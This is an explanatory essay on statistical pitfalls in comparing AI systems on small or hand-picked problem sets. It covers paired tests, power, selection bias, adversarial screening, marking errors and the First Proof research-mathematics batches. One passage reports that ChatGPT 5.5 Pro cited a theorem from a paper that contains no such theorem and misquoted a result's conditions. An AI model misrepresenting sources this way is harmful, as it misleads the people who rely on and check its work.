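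OpenAI's o3 scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how generously one gives partial credit. o4-mini-high scored 83% with web search and 65% without it. Partial credit would raise the first score to 86% and leave the second unchanged. o4-mini-high solved problems 8, 9, 13 and 18 only with search, and one part of problem 10 only without it.

In a footnote, Davis estimated how likely such a result was to arise by chance. He treated the test as 24 separate questions, because two of the problems had three parts each. He assumed that both variants answered every question correctly with the same probability q, independently of each other. He then calculated the chance that one variant would get four more answers right than the other while missing only one question that the other got right. This chance peaked at about 0.05, when q was 0.85.

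The event he described differs slightly from the one he observed. On the 24 questions, o4-mini-high got 20 right with search and 17 without it. The version with search won four disagreements and lost one, so its net lead was three. The figure of 0.05 is right for a net lead of at least four with at most one loss. With q still at 0.85, other definitions of a result "at least this extreme" give higher probabilities.

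| What counts as at least this extreme | Probability |
|---|---|
| The variant with search leads by four or more and loses at most one disagreement | 0.05 |
| It wins at least four disagreements and loses at most one | 0.08 |
| It leads by three or more | 0.15 |
| Either variant leads by three or more | 0.31 |
| Exact test: a 4–1 or 5–0 split of five disagreements, in either direction | 0.375 |

The limit of one loss makes a large difference because it excludes results such as 7–2 from the first two rows, even though 7–2 is a bigger net lead than 4–1. Someone who chooses the definition after seeing the results can easily make luck seem less likely than it was. The exact test takes the number of disagreements as given, so it needs no assumption about q or about all questions being equally hard.

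Davis conceded that his calculation was "not a kosher way to do statistics" with hand-picked problems, and the exact test doesn't solve that problem either. He thought the results suggested a substantial advantage for web search but that the sample was too small for a confident conclusion, and a p-value of 0.375 supports his caution. He attributed the one disagreement that favoured the other system to random variation. Random variation could also explain some of the four that favoured web search, since he describes no repeated runs that would rule it out.

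He was even less sure that o4-mini-high with search was better than o3. By his marks, it solved two of the 24 questions that o3 missed, and o3 solved none that it missed. A 2–0 split has a p-value of 0.5.

### How many problems are enough?

The power of a test is its probability of giving a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, the number of problems needed depends on the true gap between the systems, g, and the share of problems on which they disagree, d.

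If the systems were equally good, the observed gap on n random problems would have a standard error of √(d/n). For a significant result, the observed gap must therefore exceed about 1.96√(d/n). If the true gap is g, the observed gap varies around g with a standard error of √((d − g²)/n). It will exceed the threshold 80% of the time if g lies 0.84 of these standard errors above it:

g = 1.96√(d/n) + 0.84√((d − g²)/n)

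Solving for n gives

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))²/g²

| True gap (points) | Problems with a disagreement | Problems needed for 80% power | Typical split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 33 | 12–2 |
| 10 | 20% | 155 | 23–8 |
| 5 | 20% | 625 | 78–47 |

These figures assume independent problems from the target population, one run per problem and a two-sided test at the 5% level. They also use a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for the smallest set. With the exact test, 33 problems give about 77% power and 36 give about 81%. Kotawala's formula uses the smaller standard error, √((d − g²)/n), throughout and gives slightly lower numbers (27, 149 and 620).

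A few dozen problems are enough to detect a gap of 30 points but far too few to detect a gap of five. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of problems needed. For a given gap, a tester also needs more problems if the systems disagree more often, because the extra disagreements mostly cancel out, with some favoring one system and some the other. If two systems with a true gap of 10 points disagreed on 40% of the problems instead of 20%, a tester would need about 310 problems instead of 155.

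If only full marks count as correct, the 2023 plug-ins disagreed on 19% of the Arbitrary Numerical problems, and Code Interpreter led by 12.5 percentage points. If those were the true rates, a tester would need about 92 problems for an 80% chance of detecting this gap. With 32 problems, the exact test would detect it only about one time in five.

Repeated runs can help more when comparing two systems than when scoring one, because shared difficulty cancels out and run-to-run variation makes up more of the remaining variation. If two identical systems each have a 90% chance of solving half the problems and a 10% chance of solving the others, one run of each will disagree on 18% of the problems on average. If a tester averages many runs on each problem, the differences between the two systems' scores shrink towards zero.

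*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that results typically varied more from run to run than from the choice of questions. Averaging each problem's results over many runs could let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. The exact test requires a single solved-or-not mark per problem, so a tester who averages runs would use a test for graded marks, such as the one that randomly reverses the signs of the per-problem differences.

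### Comparing many systems

Four systems make six pairs to compare. If all four are equally good and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, six independent comparisons would have a 26% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). These comparisons are not independent, because each system appears in three of them. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found a false alarm in 19% of cases. The exact test is conservative on small sets, which would lower this figure, but the risk still grows with each added system.

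The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. This makes the limit hard to meet with a small set of problems. If every disagreement favors the same system, six disagreements are enough for one comparison, but eight are needed for six comparisons and ten for fifteen. Holm's method is somewhat less strict. It applies the Bonferroni limit to the smallest p-value, then divides 5% by one fewer comparison for each successive p-value, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit.

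Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, but only three did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another defensible statistical model.

Fewer questions can be enough if the systems differ more. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested nine models on accounting tasks, with 156 to 160 tasks available for each pair. After correction for all 36 comparisons, 34 gaps were still significant. The two exceptions were between neighbours in the ranking, with gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points. Three other gaps between neighbours, of 3.7 or 3.8 points, passed only narrowly. (The correction there limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, which is less strict than trying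 to avoid any false alarm at all.)

Picking the winner from a long list also tends to exaggerate its score, because the top system is often both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark with 140 language tasks and 81 models, the top score fell from 69.8 to 67.9 after adjustment, and four models belonged in the leading group. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in their leading group.

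Even with only two systems, a reported result can be one of several comparisons that were tried. The 2023 results cover three problem sets, and there are at least two ways to treat partial credit. Someone who tried every combination and reported only the 5–1 split would have given Code Interpreter several chances to look better. Testers can avoid this by choosing the main comparison and the marking rule before they see any results.

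### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the set was too small to reveal it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examined methods that help AI models answer questions about long videos. With 200 questions, its comparisons between ways of choosing video frames had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 8.3 to 10.4 points. Published gains from such methods are typically 1 to 5 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" on 200 questions is very weak evidence about whether those gains are real.

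An interval for the gap is more informative. For the 5–1 split on 32 problems, a common small-sample method, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction, gives a 95% interval from a 4-point lead for Wolfram Alpha to a 28-point lead for Code Interpreter. The result is compatible with both no difference and a large one.

The p-value of 0.22 is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the systems are equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for small paired comparisons, partly because these can give the probability that one system is better. In a simple version, a tester might start by treating every possible share of disagreements won by Code Interpreter as equally plausible. After a 5–1 split, the probability that Code Interpreter would win more than half of such disagreements in the long run is 94%.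 If the 0.75 scores count as solutions, the split becomes 5–4 and the probability falls to 62%. The 94% figure therefore depends on how three marks are counted. It also depends on the starting assumption, since a tester who began by expecting the plug-ins to be nearly equal would get a lower probability.

To show that two systems are nearly equal, a tester has to decide how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. If the limit is 5 percentage points and the systems disagree on 20% of the problems, the tester would need about 310 problems to get a 95% interval that narrow, even if the disagreements split evenly.

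## What changes when the problems were picked by hand?

Intervals and p-values are usually explained in terms of random draws from a target population, but Davis and Aaronson's 105 problems were not drawn that way. The exact test is still valid for a narrower hypothesis, that the two systems have equal chances of success on each of these particular problems. If that is true and their runs are independent, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either system, however the problems were chosen, as long as nobody chose them by looking at the systems' answers. The 18–0 split between o1-preview and GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha is very strong evidence against this hypothesis.

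A tester can also still predict how the systems would score on the same problems next time, but only by running each problem several times. If GPT-4 had always given the same answer to each problem with a given plug-in, the 5–1 split on Davis's numerical problems would have recurred in every run, and its p-value of 0.22 would have been irrelevant to that prediction.

When problems are picked by hand, the inference from the results to other problems fails. The interval of 18% to 49% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter applies to a population from which Davis's 32 problems could be a random draw. The closest candidate is "problems that Davis might have written in 2023", which is not what people usually mean when they ask how good a system is at physics.

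*Against statistical significance* (Koplenig, 2019) similarly argues that linguists who work with collections of naturally occurring text should give up significance tests, because the assumptions that would let them infer from the collection to the language do not hold. Giving up the tests would go too far for AI comparisons, because a test of whether two systems differ on these problems doesn't need the problems to be a sample of anything.

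### Treating a few words as if they were all words

Psychologists were having this argument by 1973, when Herbert Clark criticized his field in "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark used and Coleman had proposed in 1964.

Suppose people do some task, such as spelling, equally well with nouns and verbs, but one experimenter believes they do better with nouns and another believes they do better with verbs. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests a group of people on them. The first happens to get easy nouns and finds a significant advantage for nouns, while the second happens to get easy verbs and finds the opposite. Either could get the same result again with new people and the same words, but neither result is true of nouns and verbs in general. Both experimenters treated the people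 as a sample but mistakenly treated the words they had picked as if they were the whole language.

In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests which allowed for only one of the two kinds of variation could, in extreme cases, raise false alarms at least ten times as often as intended. Brain-imaging researchers have made the same mistake with pictures and sounds. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most of them would doubt a study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many rely on equally few stimuli.

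Clark's remedy was to count variation between words as a source of error, alongside variation between people. *DEPART* (2026) uses the modern form of this remedy, a statistical model with "crossed random effects", to compare seven language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. The statistical model includes a separate random adjustment for each pairing of model with language, benchmark with language, and benchmark with model.

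The remedy still requires a random sample. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial on such models, treats the stimuli in a study as a random sample of those the researchers could have presented. Both experimenters in the thought experiment sampled their stimuli this way, so a better analysis would have corrected their error, but it would not have helped an experimenter who chose nouns that she found interesting.

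Even a tester who samples problems at random usually makes many choices by hand. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list, using 500 random lists in each condition. With 20-item lists of "mango" and "peach", it was right 48% of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 30%. The usual margin of error for 500 lists is only about four points, but it accounts only for the random sampling of lists. It leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing the wording and the words to count. Someone writing a physics problem makes many such choices in every paragraph.

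### How a slight preference shrinks a sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much error a non-random choice produces. Suppose that the target population has N problems and that a tester uses n of them, a fraction f = n/N. For each problem in the population, let R be 1 if the tester chose it and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 if the system solves it and 0 otherwise. Then

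score on the chosen problems − score on the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between R and G across the population, and σ is the standard deviation of G.

The identity holds however the tester chose the problems. The score on the chosen problems is the average of R × G divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), where the square root is the standard deviation of R, and dividing it by f gives the formula.

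If the tester uses every problem in the population, f is 1 and the error is zero. Hand-picking therefore adds no error to claims about the chosen problems themselves, because those problems are then the whole population. If the tester draws problems at random, ρ averages zero and its size is typically about 1/√(N − 1), which is tiny for a large population.

Imagine a population of 10,000 problems, of which a system can solve exactly half. An author with a liking for awkward questions picks 50, and the system can solve 18 of them. Its score is 36%, which is 14 points too low. Here √((1 − f)/f) is 14.1 and σ is 0.5, so ρ must be about −0.02:

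−0.02 × 14.1 × 0.5 ≈ −0.14

Meng converts such a correlation into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn problems that would have the same typical error. To a close approximation it is

f/((1 − f)ρ²)

With f = 0.005 and ρ = −0.02, this comes to about 13. If the author's taste reliably produces this correlation, the 50 problems carry as much information about the population as 13 chosen at random.

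A correlation (ρ) of 0.02 is not small for a set like this, because ρ cannot get far from zero when a tester uses so few of the available problems. Even if the author had picked 50 problems that the system could not solve at all, ρ would have been only −0.07.

Nobody can estimate ρ from the chosen problems, because R is 1 for all of them. Meng could calculate ρ for a large survey of American voters in 2016 only because the election later revealed the true result. Davis's problems have no defined population, so there is no true result to compare with.

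The identity also covers comparisons. If G is system A's mark minus system B's on each problem, ρ is the correlation between the author's choices and A's advantage. A preference for hard problems may lower both scores equally and leave the gap unchanged, but a preference for geometry will distort the gap if one system is better at geometry. For two equally good systems that disagree on 20% of the population, σ is 0.45, so a correlation of only 0.01 would give A a lead of about six points, or three problems out of 50. Choosing 50 problems at random typically produces an error of about the same size.

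Davis and Aaronson developed the 2023 problems with Wolfram Alpha in mind, before they knew of Code Interpreter. This could have biased the comparison in favour of Wolfram Alpha, if they thought of problems that suit it, or against it, if they tried to find its limits. We can't tell from the marks whether either happened.

### A ranking that depends on two people's tastes

On numerical problems, Code Interpreter did better on Davis's set and Wolfram Alpha did slightly better on Aaronson's. Which system leads overall depends on how much each set counts. If Aaronson's set gets a share w of the weight and Davis's gets the rest, Code Interpreter's lead in percentage points is

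5.47 × (1 − w) − 2.5 × w

because it scored 31.25% against 25.78% on Davis's set and 69% against 71.5% on Aaronson's. The lead disappears when w is 5.47/7.97, or about 69%.

| Weight on Aaronson's problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.8% | 31.3% |
| 38% (every problem counts equally) | 43.4% | 45.8% |
| 50% (each author counts equally) | 48.6% | 50.1% |
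| 69% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 75% | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| 100% | 71.5% | 69.0% |

Aaronson's problems had a weight of 38% only because of how many problems each man wrote. If Aaronson had written more than 70 problems instead of 20, with the same success rates, Wolfram Alpha would have come out ahead on the combined numerical problems. Including Davis's Calculation-Free set, with all of Davis's problems counting equally, only slightly changes the weight at which the two systems tie, to 71%.

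Wolfram Alpha's lead on Aaronson's problems was half a mark, which is too small to show that it was better at that kind of problem. With one more mark there, Code Interpreter would have been ahead at every weighting. Even if a larger test confirmed that each system was better at one kind of problem, anyone who wanted a single winner would still have to decide how much tedious calculation matters compared with questions that physicists enjoy, which depends on what the system is for.

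### Choosing problems because a system fails them

Many people choose test problems by trying candidates on a system and keeping the ones it gets wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses and to make hard tests when the old ones have become too easy. It also puts the system used for screening at a disadvantage in a comparison with another.

Suppose two systems, A and B, each solve half of a large pool of candidate problems. For A, half the problems are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. B has the same mix of easy and hard problems, but a quarter of A's hard problems are easy for B, and a quarter of A's easy problems are hard for B.

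The author runs A once on every candidate problem and keeps the ones it fails. Nine tenths of these are hard for A, and the rest are easy ones that it happened to fail. B has a 30% chance of solving a problem that is hard for A (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90%) and a 70% chance of solving one that is easy for A, so it solves 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70%, or 34%, of the screened set.

| Problems used | A's score | B's score |
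|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50% | 50% |
| Those A failed, counting its original answers | 0% | 34% |
| Those A failed, after a fresh run of A | 18% | 34% |

Running A again removes the part of its handicap that came from bad luck, but B still leads by 16 points even though the systems are equally good. On a set of 30 screened problems, A's original answers would all be wrong and B would solve about ten. The exact test would give this 10–0 split a p-value of 0.002, but it assumes that each disagreement could have favoured either system, and the screening ruled out any that favoured A.

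The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If two equally good systems each solve a share p of the candidates and disagree on a share d, then each one alone solves d/2. B will therefore solve

(d/2)/(1 − p)

of the problems that A failed. The more the systems differ in their strengths, the more unfair the screened set is.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on 18 language models, which were much smaller than today's. They used four existing sets of questions about language and common sense. For each set, they chose one model as the "adversary" and trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions. They removed the questions these classifiers usually got right, then tested all 18 models on the rest.

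Screening with stronger adversaries generally made the questions harder for every model. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After screening with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, when guessing would score about 33%. But the models' ranking changed with the adversary, partly because their scores were so close that chance could reorder them. On the two sets of commonsense questions, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

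Phang and colleagues then looked at how each model ranked on the questions it had been used to screen. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly all dropped several places, and none rose. The model being evaluated and the one used for screening were fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model, so the disadvantage can carry over between related models. A tester who screens problems with one company's model might also put that model's successor at a disadvantage.

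Screening also tends to keep questions with doubtful answers. Two of the sets included five people's judgements on each question, and the stronger the adversary, the less these people agreed on the questions that remained. Some of these questions may have been difficult, but others were perhaps ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. Screening can keep such a question because the adversary gave a right answer that was marked wrong.

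There is less evidence about questions written to fool a model, because Phang and colleagues had only two collections of such questions. Both were hard for all models. In two rounds of one collection, the model the writers were trying to fool scored markedly below chance, while most others scored about at chance.

Davis and Aaronson wrote all their problems before any testing, so they could not screen them against the systems' answers. But an author can still screen problems mentally, from experience with similar systems. *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science* reports an experiment by Forster in which researchers who looked through a list of test items could accurately predict how quickly people would respond to them. Anyone who has read hundreds of language-model answers may have a similar feel for which questions will cause trouble, and may choose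 problems by it without meaning to.

### Showcase examples

The opposite bias arises when someone chooses problems because a system solved them. If the set in the example above contained A's successes instead of its failures, A would score 100% on its original answers and 82% on a fresh run, while B would score 66%. A would then look better than B, although the two systems are equally good.

Successes are hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. Someone who tries 50 problems on a system with a 10% success rate will have about five correct solutions to show. Retrying a single problem has a similar effect. If the system solves it one time in ten, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

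Collections of embarrassing failures have the same problem, and combining them with collections of successes does not correct it. Ball and colleagues observe that a growing number of successes and failures does little to settle how capable or reliable language models are. Ten successes chosen by an enthusiast and ten failures chosen by a sceptic together give a success rate of 50%, whatever the system can do.

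Davis and Aaronson opened their paper with three problems that both systems solved and three that both failed. These examples don't mislead readers, who can see how typical the six are because the paper also gives the mark for every problem and the authors put the annotated output online.

### Are large benchmarks any better?

A defender of small hand-picked sets could rightly point out that large benchmarks are rarely random samples either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling, and 17.1% used it at least in part.

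Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are readily available, was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks. In one place the review reports that another 27.0% combined it with other methods, but elsewhere it gives 27.0% as the share that used it at all, so the total could be 27% or 39%. More than half (55.2%) used at least some "targeted" sampling, in which the authors define a range of tasks and deliberately choose items from it. This is also picking by hand, though readers can at least compare the items with the stated range. Authors wrote new items for 43.3% of the benchmarks. Only 16.0% used a statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare results.

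These percentages are approximate. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without going through these conferences. Even if the error were large, random sampling would still be in the minority.

The objection to generalising from Davis and Aaronson's 105 problems also applies to many benchmarks with thousands of problems. A large benchmark does give less noisy results, and it may have enough problems in each subject for separate scores, which readers can weight for their own purposes.

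Picking more problems does not remove the bias caused by a steady preference for certain kinds. Suppose the author who liked awkward questions had used the same taste to pick 5,000 problems from a million instead of 50 from 10,000. The system would again score 36% instead of 50%. The fraction f and the correlation ρ would be unchanged, so the effective sample size would still be about 13. But the usual 95% interval would narrow from between 24% and just under 50% to between 35% and 37%, which would make the tester much more confident of the same wrong answer.

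Meng found an extreme case in the 2016 election. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly reluctant to disclose their support in surveys, which corresponded to a correlation of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support no better than a random sample of about 400. Near-complete coverage would solve the problem. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that a sample of 99% of the population has almost no error even if the selection was somewhat biased. A tester can include nearly every problem from a small, closed pool, such as last year's examination papers, but not from "university physics".

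Adding problems from new authors may help in ways that adding more from the same authors would not. Both systems scored about 40 points higher on Aaronson's numerical problems than on Davis's, and another hundred problems from each man would only measure that difference more precisely. Problems from twenty authors would begin to show how much difficulty varies by author, and some of the authors' individual preferences would cancel out.

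Drawing problems from many authors would not remove the preferences they all share. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, where students may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark could include every AIME problem ever set, written by dozens of people, and still be a poor measure of how a system handles large numbers.

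## Can marking and test conditions decide which system comes out ahead?

On a set of ten problems, each mark is worth ten percentage points, so one marking error can create or erase a lead. If a system solves half of its problems and markers get 5% of their marks wrong, equally often in each direction, the errors typically shift its score by about 0.7 percentage points on a thousand problems, but by about 7 on ten. At that error rate, when two systems are graded on ten problems each, the chance of at least one error among the twenty marks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

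Some marking errors do not average out on a larger set. If markers pass a wrong answer with probability a and fail a right one with probability b, a system that truly solves a share s of the problems gets an average score of

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + (1 − a − b)s

If markers accept 30% of wrong answers and reject no right ones, true scores of 70% and 40% become 79% and 58%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21 because the weaker system has more wrong answers for the markers to overlook. If its mistakes are harder to spot than the stronger system's, the order can reverse. If markers accepted 60% of the weaker system's wrong answers and none of the stronger system's, the weaker system would average 76% and the stronger one 70%.

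This risk is greater for long proofs than for numerical answers, although an answer key can also be wrong, as Chandra and colleagues found with theirs. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges of university-level proofs with human markers and found that several AI judges were too generous. Llama 4 Maverick inflated the average score by up to 0.36, on a scale where human markers gave the best system 0.91. In discrete mathematics, the human markers' averages for GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by only 0.09.

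### Research mathematics, ten problems at a time

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. The answers are proofs, so experts have to read them. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the first batch of ten problems in *First Proof* in February and invited anyone to try them before the solutions came out about a week later. They warned that ten questions were too few for a benchmark and that they had set no formal grading scheme.

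OpenAI at first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but later judged it incorrect. Because the set was so small, that one change lowered the company's estimate of its own score by ten percentage points.

The organisers ran and marked everything in the second batch themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from universities. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) and Moonshot (UCLA) relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Momus (Princeton) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours for the ten problems, with no human help.

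The organisers gave the 39 solutions random animal names and sent each one to two or three expert referees. The editors then gave each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes. To separate minor from major errors, the referees asked whether they would trust a competent mathematician to make the repair without checking it afterwards.

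| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
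| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | about $1,014 |

"Seven of ten solved" counts the problems that at least one of the four systems passed, and no single system passed that many. Adding another system can only raise such a count or leave it unchanged. In the third batch, all ten problems were solved by at least one system, but the best single system solved nine.

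### A missing answer and a partial one

ProofCouncil has no verdict on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness's time limit ran out. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's passing answer came from a separate retry. Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have earned a "flawless" there too, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem.

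Its score is therefore six out of ten, six out of nine or, with that benefit of the doubt, seven out of ten. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best result as "six or seven". In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June.

The missing answer also affects the exact paired test. ProofCouncil passed five problems that Momus failed, and Momus passed none that ProofCouncil failed. That 5–0 split falls just short of significance. Counting the blank on problem 6 as a failure would make it 6–0, which is significant, so the result of the test depends on a server fault. Counting it that way is reasonable if the claim is about how the system performed that day, but less so if the claim is about its mathematical ability.

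Problem 3 raises a different difficulty. It asks for which probabilities p an inequality about weighted sums of random zeros and ones always holds. Its authors had only a partial solution, which proves the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

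All three referees recommended minor revisions. The solutions from Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made larger claims than ProofCouncil's, but they relied on lemmas that are not in the sources they cited, and the referees rejected both. Under a rule that failed all partial answers, ProofCouncil would have had five passes, the same number as each of the other two systems. ProofCouncil either ties with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro or leads it by one or two problems, depending on how problems 3 and 6 are treated.

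### Where to put the pass mark

If only flawless solutions had counted, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have tied at two, with Moonshot on one and Momus on none. If major revisions had also counted as passes, the scores would have been 7, 6, 6 and 1. Partial credit uses more of the information in the verdicts, but someone has to decide how much a repairable gap is worth. In Davis and Aaronson's test, three scores of 0.75 were enough to turn a 5–1 split into 5–4.

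Marking everything as pass or fail also hides differences between solutions. Both systems' solutions to problem 4 were rejected, but ProofCouncil made progress beyond the published literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem.

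ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler error in its solution to problem 5. It misquoted a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and that gap was the main difficulty of the problem. A marker who had not looked up the citation might have passed the solution. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

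Experts did not always agree either. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every referee's recommendation. On problem 7, one of Moonshot's three referees asked for major revisions, but the editors settled on minor ones. If they had followed the strictest referee, Moonshot would have had four passes instead of five.

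Jiang and colleagues also tested their own harness, Ansatz, on the second batch in September and reported passes on all ten problems. This result cannot be compared directly with ProofCouncil's six passes. A language model, not a panel of referees, accepted nine of the solutions, and the tenth pass was for a partial answer to problem 3. Ansatz used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It continued past its original time limit on two problems, and on one of these an operator stepped in to force a consultation about strategy. The organisers had published the solutions three months earlier, although Ansatz had no web access.

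In one variant of Ansatz, the agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them, and they rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A separate AI verifier then examined 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20. After this second review, the variant's score fell from seven problems to six. Jiang and colleagues did not choose the 206 at random, so the rejection rate for the rest may differ.

### Did screening the problems hurt one entrant?

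Before the second batch, the people who wrote the candidate problems tried them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and the ordinary versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, with a 30-minute limit. They did not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because the service they used did not offer it with a guarantee that the provider would keep no data. None of the models they tried solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose.

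The screening could have put Momus at a disadvantage, since its base model had already failed on every problem in the set. The other three systems relied mainly on a model that was not used in the screening, although the closely related ChatGPT 5.5 was.

The bias from dropping problems was probably small. Only two candidates were dropped at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because an AI search found a reference that made it easy. Even if both had stayed and only Momus had solved them, it would have passed three of twelve problems, and the other systems would still have passed five or six.

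The screening results could also have influenced which problems were chosen later. Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 questions at an early stage. The organisers selected among the candidates for balance across fields, locations and perceived difficulty. If an author judged a problem harder because the models had failed on it, the disadvantage to Momus could be larger than the two dropped problems suggest.

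Momus's developers also reported signs that a timeout or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model. It is unclear how many passes Momus lost as a result.

### When a system may decline to answer

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models and settings of the batch's five entrants. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. MerLean is an academic harness that uses GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Siege is Anthropic's proof-writing workflow for Claude Opus 5.5, and Humanize uses the open-weight model Kimi K3.

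Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. A missing answer scored 0. First Proof introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues report that Siege declined problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs w, a system with probability p of being right expects to gain p − (1 − p)w by answering. Answering is worthwhile only when

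p > w/(1 + w)

If a wrong answer loses as many marks as a correct one gains (w = 1), the system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If only correct answers count (w = 0), it should always answer. Ranking the systems by number correct therefore penalises Siege for the caution that negative scoring was meant to reward.

The two ways of ranking can give different orders. The table shows what the net scores would be if every correct solution earned 1 and every incorrect one cost the same amount. (The referees' actual scores varied more than this.)

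| System | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Net if an error costs 0.25 | Net if it costs 0.5 | Net if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8.75 | 8.5 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 | −10 |

MerLean leads Siege by number correct, but Siege moves ahead if the penalty for an error is more than 0.25. The order of the other three systems does not change. Siege was right on three of the five problems it attempted, or 60%, compared with 40% for MerLean. That comparison favours Siege, because Siege chose which problems to attempt.

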